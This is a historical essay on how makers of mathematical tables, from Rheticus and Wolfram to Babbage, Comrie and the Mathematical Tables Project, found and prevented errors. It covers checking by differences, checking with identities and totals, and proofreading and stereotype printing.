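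The office changed its methods in 1933, when it began using an accounting machine made by National. Comrie had spent years looking for a commercial machine that could both take differences and build up a table from them. Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie* says he concluded that National had inadvertently manufactured a Babbage difference engine. The machine did more than Babbage's design, which could build up a table from its differences but could not form differences from values an operator supplied.

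Sadler explains that Comrie persuaded the British Association, a scientific society whose tables committee he served as secretary, to buy a machine and keep it in his office. In return for doing the Association's calculations, the office could use the machine whenever it was free. Later the Admiralty paid for a second machine, which added in degrees, minutes and seconds. The manufacturer could supply it because businesses already needed machines that added in pence.

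According to Wilkes, the operator set an entry on the machine's keyboard and pressed the operating key seven times. The machine printed the entry, then its first five differences, and finally the entry again. It rebuilt this last figure from the differences instead of copying it from the keyboard, so a mismatch between the first and last figures meant that the machine had made a mistake. If the operator set the wrong number, the two figures would agree, but the error would leave the usual pattern in the differences.

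According to *Handling Figures*, a 1936 report from London in the New Zealand newspaper The Post, the office did not duplicate or repeat its calculations. An operator could check several hundred values in an hour. The machine printed two copies, and the staff pasted one onto the sheets that went to the printer. Nobody therefore had to copy the figures by hand after the check, when a new mistake would have gone unnoticed.

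Comrie also used the machine on other people's published tables. Sadler recalls that Comrie found several thousand errors in tables of higher mathematical functions by the Japanese author Hayashi. A German table-maker, Brandenburg, had offered money for each error in his seven-figure tables, and Comrie collected for quite a number.

Other offices adapted different machines for differencing. *Application of Machines to Differencing of Tables* (Laderman and Abramowitz, 1946) describes an accounting machine that printed all differences up to the eighth for twelve-digit entries. Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took 1,500 differences an hour on a punched-card calculator, which he describes in a paper in *Proceedings Scientific Computation Forum 1948* (Grosch, 1950). His sample printout includes the successive fourth differences −358, 538, −357 and 86. These are close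 to 90 times −4, 6, −4 and 1, the pattern produced by an error of about 90 units in a single entry.

### Errors that differencing misses

An error of one unit in the last figure often goes undetected. In the earlier example, where the logarithm of 17 is given as 1.23044 instead of 1.23045, the sixth differences in that part of the table become 9, −12, 12, −16, 17, −14, 8, −2 and −5. An experienced checker might notice that the signs alternate and the sizes rise and fall, but the largest difference is 17, well within Comrie's limit of 22.

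How much a small undetected error matters depends on the table. Sadler says that Comrie would accept errors of 1, or possibly 2, in the last figures of the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, with differencing to keep them under control. Blunders of about this size can pass the fourth-difference limits, so the check suited his standard. Rice wanted every entry in his book's tables to be correct to the nearest unit, so he had the computations done twice by wholly independent methods.

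Differencing also fails when the interval is too wide. The logarithms of 1 to 7 have an interval of 1, the same as Miller's table, but the logarithm curves much more sharply there. Their differences, taken from the top of each column, are 30103, −12494, 7379, −5067, 3785 and −2983. If the logarithm of 4 were 18 units too high, the last of these would become −3343, and a checker could not tell by looking which of the two was wrong. With the seven-figure logarithms of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on, Rice gets first, second and third differences of 43214, −426 and 8, and the fourth are practically zero. Someone with a wide-interval table would have to compute values in between before differencing could be of much use.

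Blunders in adjacent entries produce overlapping patterns. If two entries in a row are both too high by e, the fourth differences change by e, −3e, 2e, 2e, −3e and e. The largest change is half that from a single blunder, so a pair of small errors is harder to find than one alone. A longer run of equal errors, such as the six entries in Taylor's table spoiled by one forgotten carry, changes the fourth differences only where the run begins and ends.

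Different errors in nearby entries can often be separated by removing one at a time. Rice gives a table of 2x³ − 25x − 40 with two wrong entries. The third differences should all be 12, but they are 12, 12, 12, 7, 27, 5, −7, 36, 4 and 12. The first wrong difference is 7, so the first wrong entry is 5 too low. Subtracting the pattern this error produces (−5, 15, −15, 5) leaves 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 20, −12, 36, 4 and 12. The first wrong difference is now 20, which suggests that another entry is 8 too high. Subtracting that error's pattern makes every third difference 12. Rice thought the method practicable for two or perhaps three neighbouring errors, provided they were large enough to leave a distinct pattern. With more errors, there may be no single answer.

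Mistakes in the subtraction can cause false alarms. One way to find them is to check that the first differences add up to the last entry minus the first. In Miller's table, the ten first differences from 10 to 20 add up to 30103, and the logarithm of 20 exceeds that of 10 by 0.30103. The same test works for each later column. Rice points out that the pattern of a disturbance also helps to identify its source. A wrong entry affects the fifth differences in the proportions 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, whereas a mistake in a first difference affects them in the proportions 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Verzuh had his machine rebuild each entry and print an asterisk wherever the result did not match the original.

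The method is weaker at the ends of a table. If the last entry is wrong by e, only the last difference in each column changes, and it changes by only e. An error a few lines further in leaves part of the pattern, which may be enough to find it. Rice works through nine half-daily values of the Moon's latitude for May 1898, one of them wrong. The only four fifth differences are 14.1, −63.4, 128.2 and −127.5 seconds of arc, close to 12.8 times 1, −5, 10 and −10. He concludes that the value for 11.0 May is 12.8 seconds too high. The best way to catch an error in the last line is to compute a few entries beyond the end of the printed table.

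Factor tables, which list the prime factors of whole numbers, cannot be checked by differences because their entries follow no smooth pattern. Reviewing a new factor table in *Shorter Notices*, L. E. Dickson (1910) observed that an entry is either exactly right or wholly wrong. Bullynck (2010), in *Factor tables 1657–1817, with notes on the birth of Number Theory*, explains that makers of factor tables relied on comparing their tables with earlier ones for this reason.

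The most serious weakness of checking by differences is that an error that varies smoothly leaves the differences smooth. If every entry is 18 units too high, none of the differences changes. On one of Prony's sheets, a starting first difference one unit too high would put the following entries out by 1, 2, 3 and eventually 99 units. All the first differences would be one unit too high, but the second and higher differences would be correct. Differencing would reveal the mistake only if someone continued it onto the next sheet, where the drift stopped.

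A faulty constant does not always have this effect. If log 3 is one unit too high on the planner's sheet, log 24 and log 30 will be one unit too high and log 27 three units. If none of the other entries between 24 and 30 depends on log 3, the sixth difference centred on 27 is then −54 instead of 4, far outside the certain limit of 32. Because the error affects some entries more than their neighbours, differencing would expose it even though duplicate computation misses it.

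Astronomical tables were more prone to smooth errors. In 1925 the almanac changed the start of its day from noon to midnight, while most of the older tables behind it still counted from noon. Sadler says that people sometimes applied the twelve-hour correction in the wrong direction, despite elaborate warnings. Anyone who did this throughout a calculation would get the correct positions for times a whole day away from those intended, so the differences would be perfectly regular and would not reveal the error.

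Comrie knew the check had this limit. The Moon's position was the sum of many terms, which different people had calculated at different times from the tables of the astronomer E. W. Brown. As an independent test, Comrie asked A. C. D. Crommelin, a retired astronomer from the Royal Observatory, to calculate the position from the same tables for dates 100 days apart. Very few of his results agreed with the office's, even within a generous margin.

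Sadler had to find out why. He discovered that Crommelin had misread some of Brown's instructions, used the tables with systematic errors and made arithmetical slips, and that even the few agreements were accidental. The Moon goes round the Earth more than three times in 100 days, so Crommelin's positions were much too far apart to check by differencing. After many visits to Crommelin's home, Sadler concluded that the office's values did follow Brown's tables, apart from a few very minor queries.

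## Checking with a second formula or a known total

If every entry in Miller's table of logarithms is 18 units too high, differencing won't detect the error, but a check by multiplication will. Since 12 × 15 = 180, the logarithms of 12 and 15 should add up to 1 plus the logarithm of 18. In the faulty table, the sum is 36 units too high but the entry for 18 is only 18 units too high, so the two sides differ by 18 units.

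An equation like this, which always holds between correct values, is called an identity. Table-makers used identities to test single entries and known totals to test whole groups. Either check is weak if the computers used the same relation to build the table. For example, the faulty log 3 on the planner's sheet makes the entries for 12 and 15 one unit too high and the entry for 18 two units too high. The sum therefore still agrees, and all three wrong entries pass the check.

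### The *Opus Palatinum*

Georg Joachim Rheticus died before finishing his trigonometric table, which gave ten-decimal values for every 10 seconds of arc. His pupil Valentinus Otho published it in 1596 as the *Opus Palatinum*. *A reconstruction of the tables of Pitiscus' Thesaurus mathematicus (1613)* (Roegel, 2011) reports that copies had reached every part of Europe before anyone noticed large errors in the first cotangents and cosecants. The errors shrank from page to page and disappeared only on the 86th.

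The cosecant of an angle is 1 divided by its sine, and the cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine. These are the values for 10″, cut to five decimals:

| | Table of 1596 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosecant | 20626.46706 | 20626.48063 |
| Cotangent | 20626.46703 | 20626.48061 |

(Roegel lists the two 1596 values the other way round, but the cosecant of a small angle is always slightly larger than its cotangent.)

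The cause was too few figures in the sines. To ten decimals, the sine of 10″ is 0.0000484814, and 1 divided by that number is 20626.46706, exactly the value in the table. The division is correct, but the sine has only six figures after its zeros, so only about the first six figures of the answer are reliable.

Duplicate computation would not have helped, because two people dividing by the same sine get the same answer. Differencing is useless on the first few lines, where the interval is as large as the angle. The cotangent falls from 20626 to 10313 and then to 6875, and its differences never become small. Differencing should have worked further down the table. At 16′40″, a hundred lines in, rounding errors from ten-place sines would typically make the sixth differences a couple of hundred times too large. So if the computers were still using ten-place sines there, either nobody took differences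 that far or nobody acted on them.

Adriaan van Roomen, a mathematician known as Romanus, was the first to spot the flaw. He tested the table with the identity

sec a + tan a = tan(a/2 + 45°).

For angles just below 90°, this means that the cosecant and cotangent of a small angle add up to the cotangent of half that angle. The values for 20″ should therefore add up to the cotangent of 10″. The ten-place sine of 20″, 0.0000969627, gives a cosecant of 10313.2442 and a cotangent of 10313.2441, which add up to 20626.4883. The table has 20626.4670 for the cotangent of 10″, which differs from this sum in the second decimal place, although the table gives ten.

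The mismatch does not show which entry is wrong. Here both sides are wrong, since the sum is 0.0077 too high and the cotangent of 10″ is 0.0136 too low. Romanus then worked out how many extra decimals the sines needed. An error in a sine changes the cosecant by roughly that error divided by the square of the sine. Half a unit in the tenth decimal of the sine can therefore shift the cosecant by 0.02 at 10″ but only by 0.00000016 at 1°, which is why the mismatch shrank as the angle grew. By the same rule, a cosecant correct to ten decimals at 10″ requires a sine correct to about nineteen.

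Otho was by then too ill to make the corrections. After his death in 1603, Bartholomäus Pitiscus, a theologian interested in mathematics, took on correcting the 86 pages. He first tried to obtain Rheticus's unpublished sines to fifteen decimals, but even these would have left the seventh decimal of the first cosecant in doubt. He eventually recomputed the small sines to twenty decimals, and the corrected edition came out in 1607.

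Pitiscus checked his multiplication in the *Thesaurus mathematicus* of 1613 by printing an extra line of digits above each multiple of certain basic values. Jean Bernoulli and Abraham Kästner both studied the book in the eighteenth century but could not work out exactly what these lines meant. Roegel's colleague Vincent Lefèvre worked it out in 2010. Each extra line is a running total of the digits below it, with nines thrown out, so its last digit is the remainder when the sum of all the digits is divided by 9.

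One of these values is 0.5176380902050415246977977. Its digits add up to 114, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 9. Doubling the number should double the remainder to 12, or 3 after subtracting 9. The digits of Pitiscus's doubled value add up to 102, which does leave a remainder of 3. A single wrong digit changes the remainder unless the error is a 0 in place of a 9 or a 9 in place of a 0. But swapping two digits leaves their sum unchanged, so this check would pass Miller's 1.27857 for 1.27875, an error that differencing finds easily.

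### Two routes to one logarithm

Natural logarithms, written ln, use e (about 2.71828) as their base instead of 10. Multiplying a number's base-10 logarithm by ln 10, about 2.302585, gives its natural logarithm. Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, spent six years computing natural logarithms to 48 decimals, and J. C. Schulze published them in 1778.

Wolfram used two or three different methods, one of which was to multiply an accurate ordinary logarithm by ln 10. The others rely on finding a multiple of the number that lies next to one with small factors. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, illustrates them with the prime 3343:

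7 × 3343 = 23,401 = 23,400 + 1, where 23,400 = 2³ × 3² × 5² × 13
13 × 61 × 3343 = 2,650,999 = 2,651,000 − 1, where 2,651,000 = 11 × 241 × 2³ × 5³

Either line gives ln 3343 from the logarithms of smaller primes and a short series. The first line adds ln 13 and the second subtracts it, so an error in ln 13 makes the two results differ by twice that error. An error in ln 5 also makes them differ, because one line uses it twice and the other three times. But both lines add ln 2 three times, so an error in ln 2 changes both results by the same amount and goes undetected. Someone choosing a second formula as a check therefore has to look at what it shares with the first, including how many times each constant is used.

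### The New York logarithms

The Mathematical Tables Project used Wolfram's table as the starting point for its natural logarithms, published in four volumes in 1941. The first two volumes cover whole numbers up to 99,999, and the other two cover decimal numbers up to 10 at intervals of 0.0001. All entries have sixteen decimals.

Wolfram gave the logarithms of every number up to 2200, and of primes and some other numbers up to 10,009. The Project used a 1794 reprint, edited by Georg Vega, which filled six gaps Wolfram had left when he fell ill. For any other composite number, a computer only had to add the logarithms of its factors, because ln AB = ln A + ln B.

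That left about 8,400 primes between 10,009 and 100,000. The numbers on either side of such a prime n are both even, so their logarithms come from smaller numbers by addition. Their product is n² − 1, which is very slightly less than n². The logarithm of n is therefore the average of its neighbours' logarithms plus a small correction:

ln n = ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/(3(2n² − 1)³) + …

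The prime 53 is small enough to show every step, although the Project could take its logarithm directly from Wolfram's table. Roegel (2017) recomputed the first volume's entries for 52 and 54 as 3.9512437185814274 and 3.9889840465642744.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Average of ln 52 and ln 54 | 3.9701138825728509 |
| 1/5617 | 0.0001780309773901 |
| 1/(3 × 5617³) | 0.0000000000018809 |
| Sum | 3.9702919135521219 |

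The correct entry ends in 1218, so the sum is one unit too high in the sixteenth decimal. Rounding in the entries for 52 and 54 caused the error. The Project avoided the problem by working to twenty decimals, which gave it four guard figures. For primes above 10,009 it needed only the first term of the series, since the second is smaller than one unit in the 25th decimal.

The workers differenced the logarithms at twenty decimals, rounded them to sixteen and differenced them again. At twenty decimals, an error of up to 2.7 units can pass Miller's sixth-difference limit, but this is less than 0.0003 of a unit in the printed table. The second differencing was meant to find mistakes in rounding, though it could still miss an error of one unit in the last figure.

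Roegel expects that some of the twenty-place values were wrong by one unit, but even if all 100,000 had been, only about ten would have had guard figures close enough to 5000 to change the last printed figure.

Differencing could also expose a wrong value taken from Wolfram. An error in ln 829 would carry over to the logarithms of the other 119 multiples of 829 below 100,000 if the computers derived them from it. These entries lie 829 lines apart, with correct entries between them, so each would produce the same pattern in the differences as a single isolated error.

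### The people who did the checking

Gertrude Blanch, who planned this work, reached the same conclusion about repeated computation as Comrie's office. The Project's historian, David Alan Grier, writes in MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* that she quickly learned computing every number two or three times was not enough, because of common-cause errors.

She also had to devise checks that her workers could carry out. According to NIST, most of them only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two people did division. The method of computing the logarithms suited this workforce because more than nine in ten entries needed only addition.

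NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project* describes a plan in which one group of computers would do each calculation and another would check it for errors. Joy Lisi Rankin writes in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* that Blanch laid out the worksheets so that workers could check one another. Floor supervisors and Blanch then reviewed the sheets. These checks would have caught addition errors, but not a mistake in the worksheet's instructions, unless a supervisor understood the mathematics well enough to see it.

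Blanch had the right background for designing such a system. She went to work as a clerk after leaving school in 1914 and rose to office manager at a hat business before studying for her doctorate at Cornell. She joined the Project through an evening class in relativity taught by Arnold Lowan, who was about to become its director. In an interview quoted in MacTutor's *Gertrude Blanch*, she recalled that he praised her homework one night on the bus home, and she told him she already had a PhD. Herbert Salzer, who worked on the last two volumes of logarithms, later called her "virtually the backbone of the project".

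Ida Rhodes helped with the higher mathematics and checked work from the floor. She was also a nurse, and spent much of the day looking after workers with tuberculosis, epilepsy and other conditions. She and Blanch began their own work in the evening, after everyone else had gone home and the telephone had stopped ringing.

A worker who knew nothing about logarithms could difference a column or add it up, then compare the result with a figure a mathematician had supplied. Mary Clem, who had only a high-school education, developed a check of this kind at the Iowa State Statistical Laboratory. The Christian Science Monitor mentions her "zero checks", which use quantities that must come to zero if the work is right. For example, the differences between a set of numbers and their average always add up to zero. The average of 2, 3 and 7 is 4, and the differences are −2, −1 and 3, which add up to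 zero.

### Adding in tens

The Project's main check by totals compared the volumes for whole numbers with the volumes for decimals. Dividing a number by 10,000 lowers its natural logarithm by 4 ln 10, so the computers produced the decimal volumes by subtracting 4 ln 10 from every twenty-place value. They then added the values in both sets in groups of ten and checked that corresponding sums differed by exactly 40 ln 10.

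Five entries are enough to show how this works. The values below come from Roegel's recomputed first volume and from the third, which Roegel also recomputed, rounded here to five decimals:

| n | ln n | ln(n/10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.91202 | −5.29832 |
| 51 | 3.93183 | −5.27851 |
| 52 | 3.95124 | −5.25910 |
| 53 | 3.97029 | −5.24005 |
| 54 | 3.98898 | −5.22136 |
| Sum | 19.75436 | −26.29734 |

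The sums differ by 46.05170, which is 20 ln 10 to five decimals. At sixteen decimals, the difference is off by two units in the last place because each entry has its own rounding error. Adding the twenty-place values kept this error far too small to appear in print.

Suppose someone swaps two digits in the entry for 53 and writes 3.97209. The first sum becomes 19.75616 and the difference becomes 46.05350, which is 180 units too large. The computer knows that the group contains an error and how large it is, but not which entry is wrong.

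If the entry for 51 is also 180 units too low, the errors cancel and the group passes. This should be rare for unrelated mistakes. At the earlier rate of one wrong entry in 500, about 8 of the 10,000 comparisons, each covering twenty entries, would contain two errors, and hardly any of those pairs would cancel exactly. A copyist is more likely to swap two entries. The sum is the same in any order, so no check by totals can find this, though differencing will.

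The check also misses errors on the shared worksheet. If ln 53 is 180 units too high before anyone subtracts 4 ln 10, the entry for 0.0053 is also 180 units too high. Both sums rise by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. The check therefore tests the subtraction of 4 ln 10, and any copying done before the sums are taken, but not the logarithms themselves. Adding up two groups of ten takes more steps than repeating ten subtractions, but it let the workers check one operation with a different one.

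To test its natural logarithms, the Project needed outside values, and it took them from A. J. Thompson's *Logarithmetica Britannica*, a large table of base-10 logarithms then being published in Britain. The workers added Thompson's values in groups of ten, multiplied each sum by ln 10 and compared the result with the sum of their own ten values. Grouping saved a great deal of labour because each group needed one long multiplication instead of ten. The workers checked the numbers from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 30,000 to 100,000, about 80,000 entries, and found no error in either table.

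This is much stronger evidence than the agreement between the Project's own volumes. Thompson's computations did not depend on the New York worksheets, so a faulty ln 3 or a badly planned formula in New York would have made the totals disagree. His logarithms for 20,000 to 30,000 had not yet appeared, but the comparison covered much of that gap indirectly. For example, 20,011 is prime, so the natural way to get ln 40,022 is to add ln 2 to ln 20,011. A mistake in ln 20,011 would then have carried over to ln 40,022, which the workers compared with Thompson's value.

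Computing the whole table a second time was hardly an option in 1941, though it is now trivial. In *Table of Natural Logarithms of All Integers from 1 to 50000* (2011), Doron Zeilberger's computer, credited as Ekhad, reproduced the first volume in 45 seconds.

### Thirteen faulty logarithms

The Project also compared the first twenty decimals of all Wolfram's logarithms with its own values. It found errors in thirteen. Seven were logarithms of primes (829, 1409, 3571, 6343, 7853, 8837 and 9623) and six were logarithms of composite numbers (1099, 1937, 1938, 2093, 4757 and 8023). Wolfram's table has more than 3,000 logarithms, so this is a very good record for one man working by hand. Roegel thinks that most of the thirteen errors, and perhaps all, were misprints rather than mistakes in calculation.

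The history of one of these errors supports this. Archibald's *New information concerning Isaac Wolfram's life and calculations* (1950) traces who reported which errors. In 1824 J. P. Kulik published a list of seventeen, including one in the logarithm of 1658, but Archibald says Kulik was mistaken about that entry. 1658 is 2 × 829, and the entry for 829 is one of the thirteen wrong ones. Kulik probably noticed that ln 2 and ln 829 did not add up to ln 1658 and blamed the wrong entry. If Wolfram calculated ln 1658 by adding ln 2 to ln 829, he must have had the right value for ln 829 at the time, and the error came in later, in copying or typesetting.

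The actual error, in 829, stayed in the table for another century. T. M. Simkiss reported it privately in 1874, and F. J. Duarte first published it in 1927. Other errors were reported repeatedly. Kulik (1824), Christoph Gudermann (1831) and A. F. D. Wackerbarth (1867) all reported the one in 1099.

Only two of the thirteen errors on the Project's list were new, those for 2093 and 8023. Since 8023 is 71 × 113, anyone could have found that error in the previous 163 years by adding Wolfram's entries for 71 and 113 and comparing the sum with his entry for 8023. The same check works for 2093, which is 7 × 13 × 23, and for four other numbers on the list. The remaining seven are primes, so testing them takes a formula like the one that uses the two neighbours, or a known multiple such as 1658.

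The table also contained errors besides the thirteen. Wolfram himself had reported mistakes in the logarithms of 7247 and 8963 in a letter of 1781, and Duarte found both still wrong in the 1794 reprint that the Project used. Neither is on the Project's list, presumably because the wrong digits come after the twentieth decimal, where the comparison stopped.

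## Copying, typesetting and proofreading

Wolfram apparently calculated the logarithm of 829 correctly, but a later slip in copying or typesetting put a wrong value in his printed table. Table-makers tried to prevent such errors by copying less, printing clearer figures, reading the proofs several times and casting the finished type into solid plates.

Compositors make a fair number of mistakes even when their copy is perfect. For the 1941 *American Air Almanac*, which gave aircraft navigators the positions of the Sun, Moon, planets and stars, a machine calculated and printed the figures, and compositors then set them by hand. According to Columbia University Computing History's *World War II American Air and Nautical Almanacs*, the first page proofs contained 840 errors, more than one per page. A page held about 3,000 figures, so the compositors got roughly one figure in 2,600 wrong.

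*A Method for Analyzing Typewriting and Typesetting Errors* (1961) reports average rates of up to 10 errors per 6,000 keystrokes. The common errors are omitted, added, wrong and transposed letters. In ordinary text, most of these produce a non-word. In a table, a missing or extra digit makes the column uneven, but a wrong digit has no such visible effect.

Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, reports that Babbage was convinced printing caused far more errors than calculation. He may have been right about where most errors began, even though eighteen of the nineteen errors in Taylor's logarithms came from carrying. Comparing a proof with the copy removes only the printer's mistakes, so the errors that remain afterward will mostly be the computer's.

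### Setting type from a printed book

In 1825 Thomas Colby was about to begin the Ordnance Survey of Ireland and needed about 250 sets of seven-figure logarithms that his men could trust and carry into the field. He encouraged his friend Babbage to publish a new table, which came out in 1827 and covered the whole numbers from 1 to 108,000.

Babbage had the compositor set his logarithm table directly from a printed book, the 1795 edition of François Callet's *Tables portatives*, instead of calculating the values himself. This avoided the mistakes that would have been made in writing out a fair copy.

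Babbage's only addition to Callet's figures was a dot printed below the last figure of an entry whenever that figure had been rounded up. In a five-figure table, for example, the 5 in 1.23045, the logarithm of 17, would have a dot. To find the rounded figures, readers compared Callet's book with Georg Vega's ten-figure table of 1794 and marked those figures in red ink.

Sometimes even ten figures were too few to round correctly to seven. Vega's logarithm of 1.0117 is 0.0050517500, which seems to round to 0.0050518. To twelve places it is 0.005051749993, so the correct seven-figure value is 0.0050517. Vega had already rounded up to get his tenth figure, and rounding up again would have made the seventh figure too high by one.

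In his preface, which Roegel reprints in full in *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)* (2012), Babbage says that the readers found 93 entries in Vega ending in 500. He worked out many of the early ones to fifteen figures and consulted Prony's manuscript tables for others during a visit to Paris. If he had rounded all 93 up, about half would probably have been wrong by one unit in the last place.

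Rounding causes many more errors when the source has only one more figure than the new table. The 1943 review column *Recent Mathematical Tables* quotes Comrie on a navigation table by A. A. Ageton, who had cut six-figure values to five without finding out which way to round a final 5. Comrie estimated that one entry in twenty was wrong. This is the expected rate, since one six-figure value in ten ends in 5 and about half of those will be rounded the wrong way.

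### Figures that are hard to misread

Babbage and Colby examined a large collection of tables to find out why some were easier to read than others. They decided that legibility depended on both the type size and the space between lines relative to it. They preferred digits of equal height, because old-style digits, some of which rise above the line while others hang below it, fill up that space. They also moved the vertical rules towards the column on the left, leaving a white strip in front of each column to guide the eye.

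Babbage printed the first edition on bright yellow paper, and he later filled 21 volumes with specimens of different inks and papers. Colby told him that the colour did not matter as long as the paper was tough, because his assistants were wearing out the first pages. A century later, Comrie went back to old-style digits, which he thought were less tiring and so less likely to be misread. Campbell-Kelly says Babbage was plainly wrong about both the digits and the paper, but it is not clear that anyone had counted misreadings to test this.

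One of Babbage's improvements created a new kind of misprint. To save space, his table gave only the last four figures of most entries, and the user took the first three from further left or higher up. The line for 13,580 to 13,589 starts with 132, but from 13,584 onwards the first three figures are 133. Babbage showed the change by printing the fourth figure in smaller type from there to the end of the line. At 13,588 the first edition had the correct digits, 1555, but with a full-sized 1. A user following this rule would have read the logarithm as 0.1321555 instead of 0.1331555, an error of 10,000 units in the last place.

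A. D. Stanley reported eleven more misprints of this type in the 1831 edition. The proofreaders probably missed them because they were comparing digits. Callet, Hutton and Vega had marked the change with a gap, a bar or a star instead, so their books did not show what size each figure should be.

### Nine readings

Babbage had the proofs read nine times:

| Reading | Compared with | Printed from |
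|---|---|---|
| 1 | Callet, with the red marks | Loose type |
| 2 | Charles Hutton, 1804 | Loose type |
| 3 | Vega, 1794 | Loose type |
| 4 | Vega to 100,000, then Callet | Corrected type |
| 5 | Henry Briggs, 1633, first 20,000 numbers only | Corrected type |
| 6 | Vega, as far as 47,500 | Plates |
| 7 | William Gardiner, 1742 | Plates |
| 8 | Taylor, 1792 | Plates |
| 9 | Taylor again, with different readers | Plates |

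The readers found 32 errors before the printer cast the plates. Ten were wrong figures in the logarithms, four were in the column of differences and eighteen were in the dots, which Babbage says were much harder to correct. Eight of the ten wrong figures were on the first sheet, before the printing house had established its routine. Readings of the plates revealed eight more errors, seven in the logarithms and one in the differences.

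Ten wrong figures is surprisingly few for a table with about 98,000 entries above 10,000, each printed with at least four figures. At the *Air Almanac*'s rate, the compositors would have made about 150 mistakes. Lardner says the 32 errors were in the sheets read immediately before the plates were made. If so, earlier readings had already removed the other mistakes. Babbage's wording neither confirms this nor rules it out, and the printing house may have corrected its own proofs before sending them out.

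Proofreading introduced one of the errors found in the plates. The logarithm of 24,626 ends in 3939, and the first three readings left those figures unchanged because the readers used tables corrected from Vega. A different set of readers then changed them to 3940 because their uncorrected tables contained an old misprint. The printer cast the plate with the wrong value, and later readers noticed the error and traced its source.

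A proofreader who finds that the proof disagrees with an older table must, like Maskelyne's comparer, work out which figure is wrong. Proofreaders naturally tend to change the proof to match the older table, and this is usually correct because new type has more mistakes than a well-used table. It is safer, though, to look the value up in a third table, or calculate it, before changing anything.

### Stereotype plates

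A single figure can fall out of a page of movable type, as probably happened in Vlacq's table. This cannot happen once the printer has cast a stereotype plate from a mould of the whole page. Campbell-Kelly says that Callet's 1795 tables were the first to be stereotyped, and suggests that Babbage chose them partly for that reason.

Plates also preserve the work of the proofreaders. When compositors set a new edition from scratch, they make new mistakes, and a good table can get worse. Hutton says in the preface to his *Mathematical tables* that he undertook the work because the fifth edition of Henry Sherwin's once very useful book was so incorrectly printed. With plates, a printer can correct each error as users report it and leave everything else untouched. Babbage expected that tables printed this way would, "by the gradual extirpation of error, at last become perfect". He therefore had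 only a few copies printed at first, with a list of errata so that owners could correct their copies by hand.

Publishers reprinted the table from the original plates until 1889 and corrected logarithms as errors came to light. But Roegel finds that a list of constants at the back kept most of its many mistakes, presumably because few people used it. For the 1912 edition the publisher had the whole table typeset again, perhaps because the plates were lost or worn out.

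### The last 8,000 numbers

In the 1920s James Henderson noted that the part of Babbage's table beyond 100,000 contained many errors. In the 1962 edition of their *Index of Mathematical Tables*, Fletcher, Miller, Rosenhead and Comrie reported a check of this part against a German table of 1910. The check found two serious errors and 450 entries wrong by one unit in the last figure.

Campbell-Kelly blames the proofreading, which had certainly gone badly. In the summer of 1826, while Babbage was in Paris, the printer went bankrupt, and moving the job to another firm delayed it by several weeks. Colby was supervising the readings in London but was about to leave for Ireland. He admitted that the reading had been skimped, "particularly in the latter part of the work", and tried to finish it in wind and rain from a tent on a hilltop about 2,800 feet high. The survey needed the tables, so copies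 were printed before the last readings were complete.

Haste probably explains only a small part of the errors. Vega's table, the best one the proofreaders had, stopped at 100,000, and Gardiner's stopped at 102,100. For most of the last 8,000 numbers, the main book they could check against was Callet's, from which the compositors had set the type. Even a perfect reading against Callet would have left his errors in Babbage's table.

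The two serious errors, probably those at 102,467 and 106,888, support this. William Galbraith listed both in 1845 as errors common to Callet, Babbage, Hutton and an edition of Vega, and thought Callet had made them first. At 102,467, the table has 0.01058492 instead of 0.01058402. The small errors fit too, since Roegel says Callet never worried about the accuracy of last figures. About one entry in eighteen was wrong (450 in 8,000). That is close to Ageton's one in twenty, so Callet may also have shortened his values from a source with only one more figure.

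Two of the seven logarithms in the 1827 errata were also for numbers above 100,000. One had 5568 instead of 5368 and the other 6552 instead of 6562, so someone was still reading this part closely enough to catch single wrong digits.

### Comrie's rules

By 1936 the *Nautical Almanac* had nearly 1,000 pages and about two million figures, and Comrie's office had firm rules for printing them. The Post gives two reasons for pasting the National machine's printed figures straight into the printer's copy. The compositor could read them easily, and the printer knew that nobody would later ask him to correct a copyist's mistakes.

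Correcting type was itself a source of error. When the printers of the 1941 *Air Almanac* returned their corrected proofs, 68 errors remained, all from faulty corrections. They had made about one correction in twelve incorrectly.

The office had also found that punching figures onto cards was more accurate than copying them by hand, even though its operators punched three or four holes a second. It explained that a fast operator keys each figure immediately on seeing it, while a copyist reads a group of figures and has time to mix them up while turning to the other sheet.

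Many printing houses read proofs in pairs, with one person reading the copy aloud while the other followed the proof. In Comrie's office, each reader always worked alone, with the copy and the proof side by side. A pair took as long as one person, so the work cost twice as much. The office also held that people are bad at comparing a number they hear with a number they see.

The Post gives no figures for either claim. If the first is right, the office could have each page read twice by different people with the same labour as one reading by a pair. If either method catches nine errors in ten, one reading by a pair would leave 100 errors out of 1,000, while two independent readings would leave about 10.

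Once the type was correct, the printer cast plates, and the more experienced readers examined proofs taken from them. They looked for figures that had been sound in the type but were damaged in casting, and for the sorts of errors they knew tended to survive the computing and the first reading.

### Printing without a compositor

All the rules described so far still require a person to set the type. Babbage meant his calculating engine to do this too. According to *Automatic Computation*, the design included automatic typesetting, printing and the production of moulds for stereotype plates, but he never completed the machine.

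Photo-offset printing avoids typesetting by using a camera to copy a finished page onto a printing plate. *Recent Mathematical Tables* records that the Mathematical Tables Project used the process for its *Miscellaneous Physical Tables*, dated 1941 and distributed in 1943. Every copy reproduces the page that the staff checked, including any mistakes left on it, so if a typist prepares the page, someone still has to proofread the typing. Babbage had wished for a method like this in the 1830s for reprinting old tables, since setting them in type was "always expensive and liable to error".

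Wallace Eckert, an astronomer at Columbia University, moved to the US Naval Observatory in 1940 to run its almanac office. The first proofs of his 1941 *Air Almanac* contained 840 errors. His staff eventually removed them all, but Eckert called the process demoralizing as well as costly. He saw little sense in producing nearly perfect figures by machine and then letting a printer introduce errors.

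From the 1942 edition on, the office printed its pages directly from the punched cards that held the results. The standard IBM accounting machine printed six characters to the inch, too few for a compact book, so engineers fitted it with half-width type and each page went through twice. The first pass printed the odd-numbered card columns and the second printed the even-numbered ones, shifted by half a space, which gave twelve characters to the inch.

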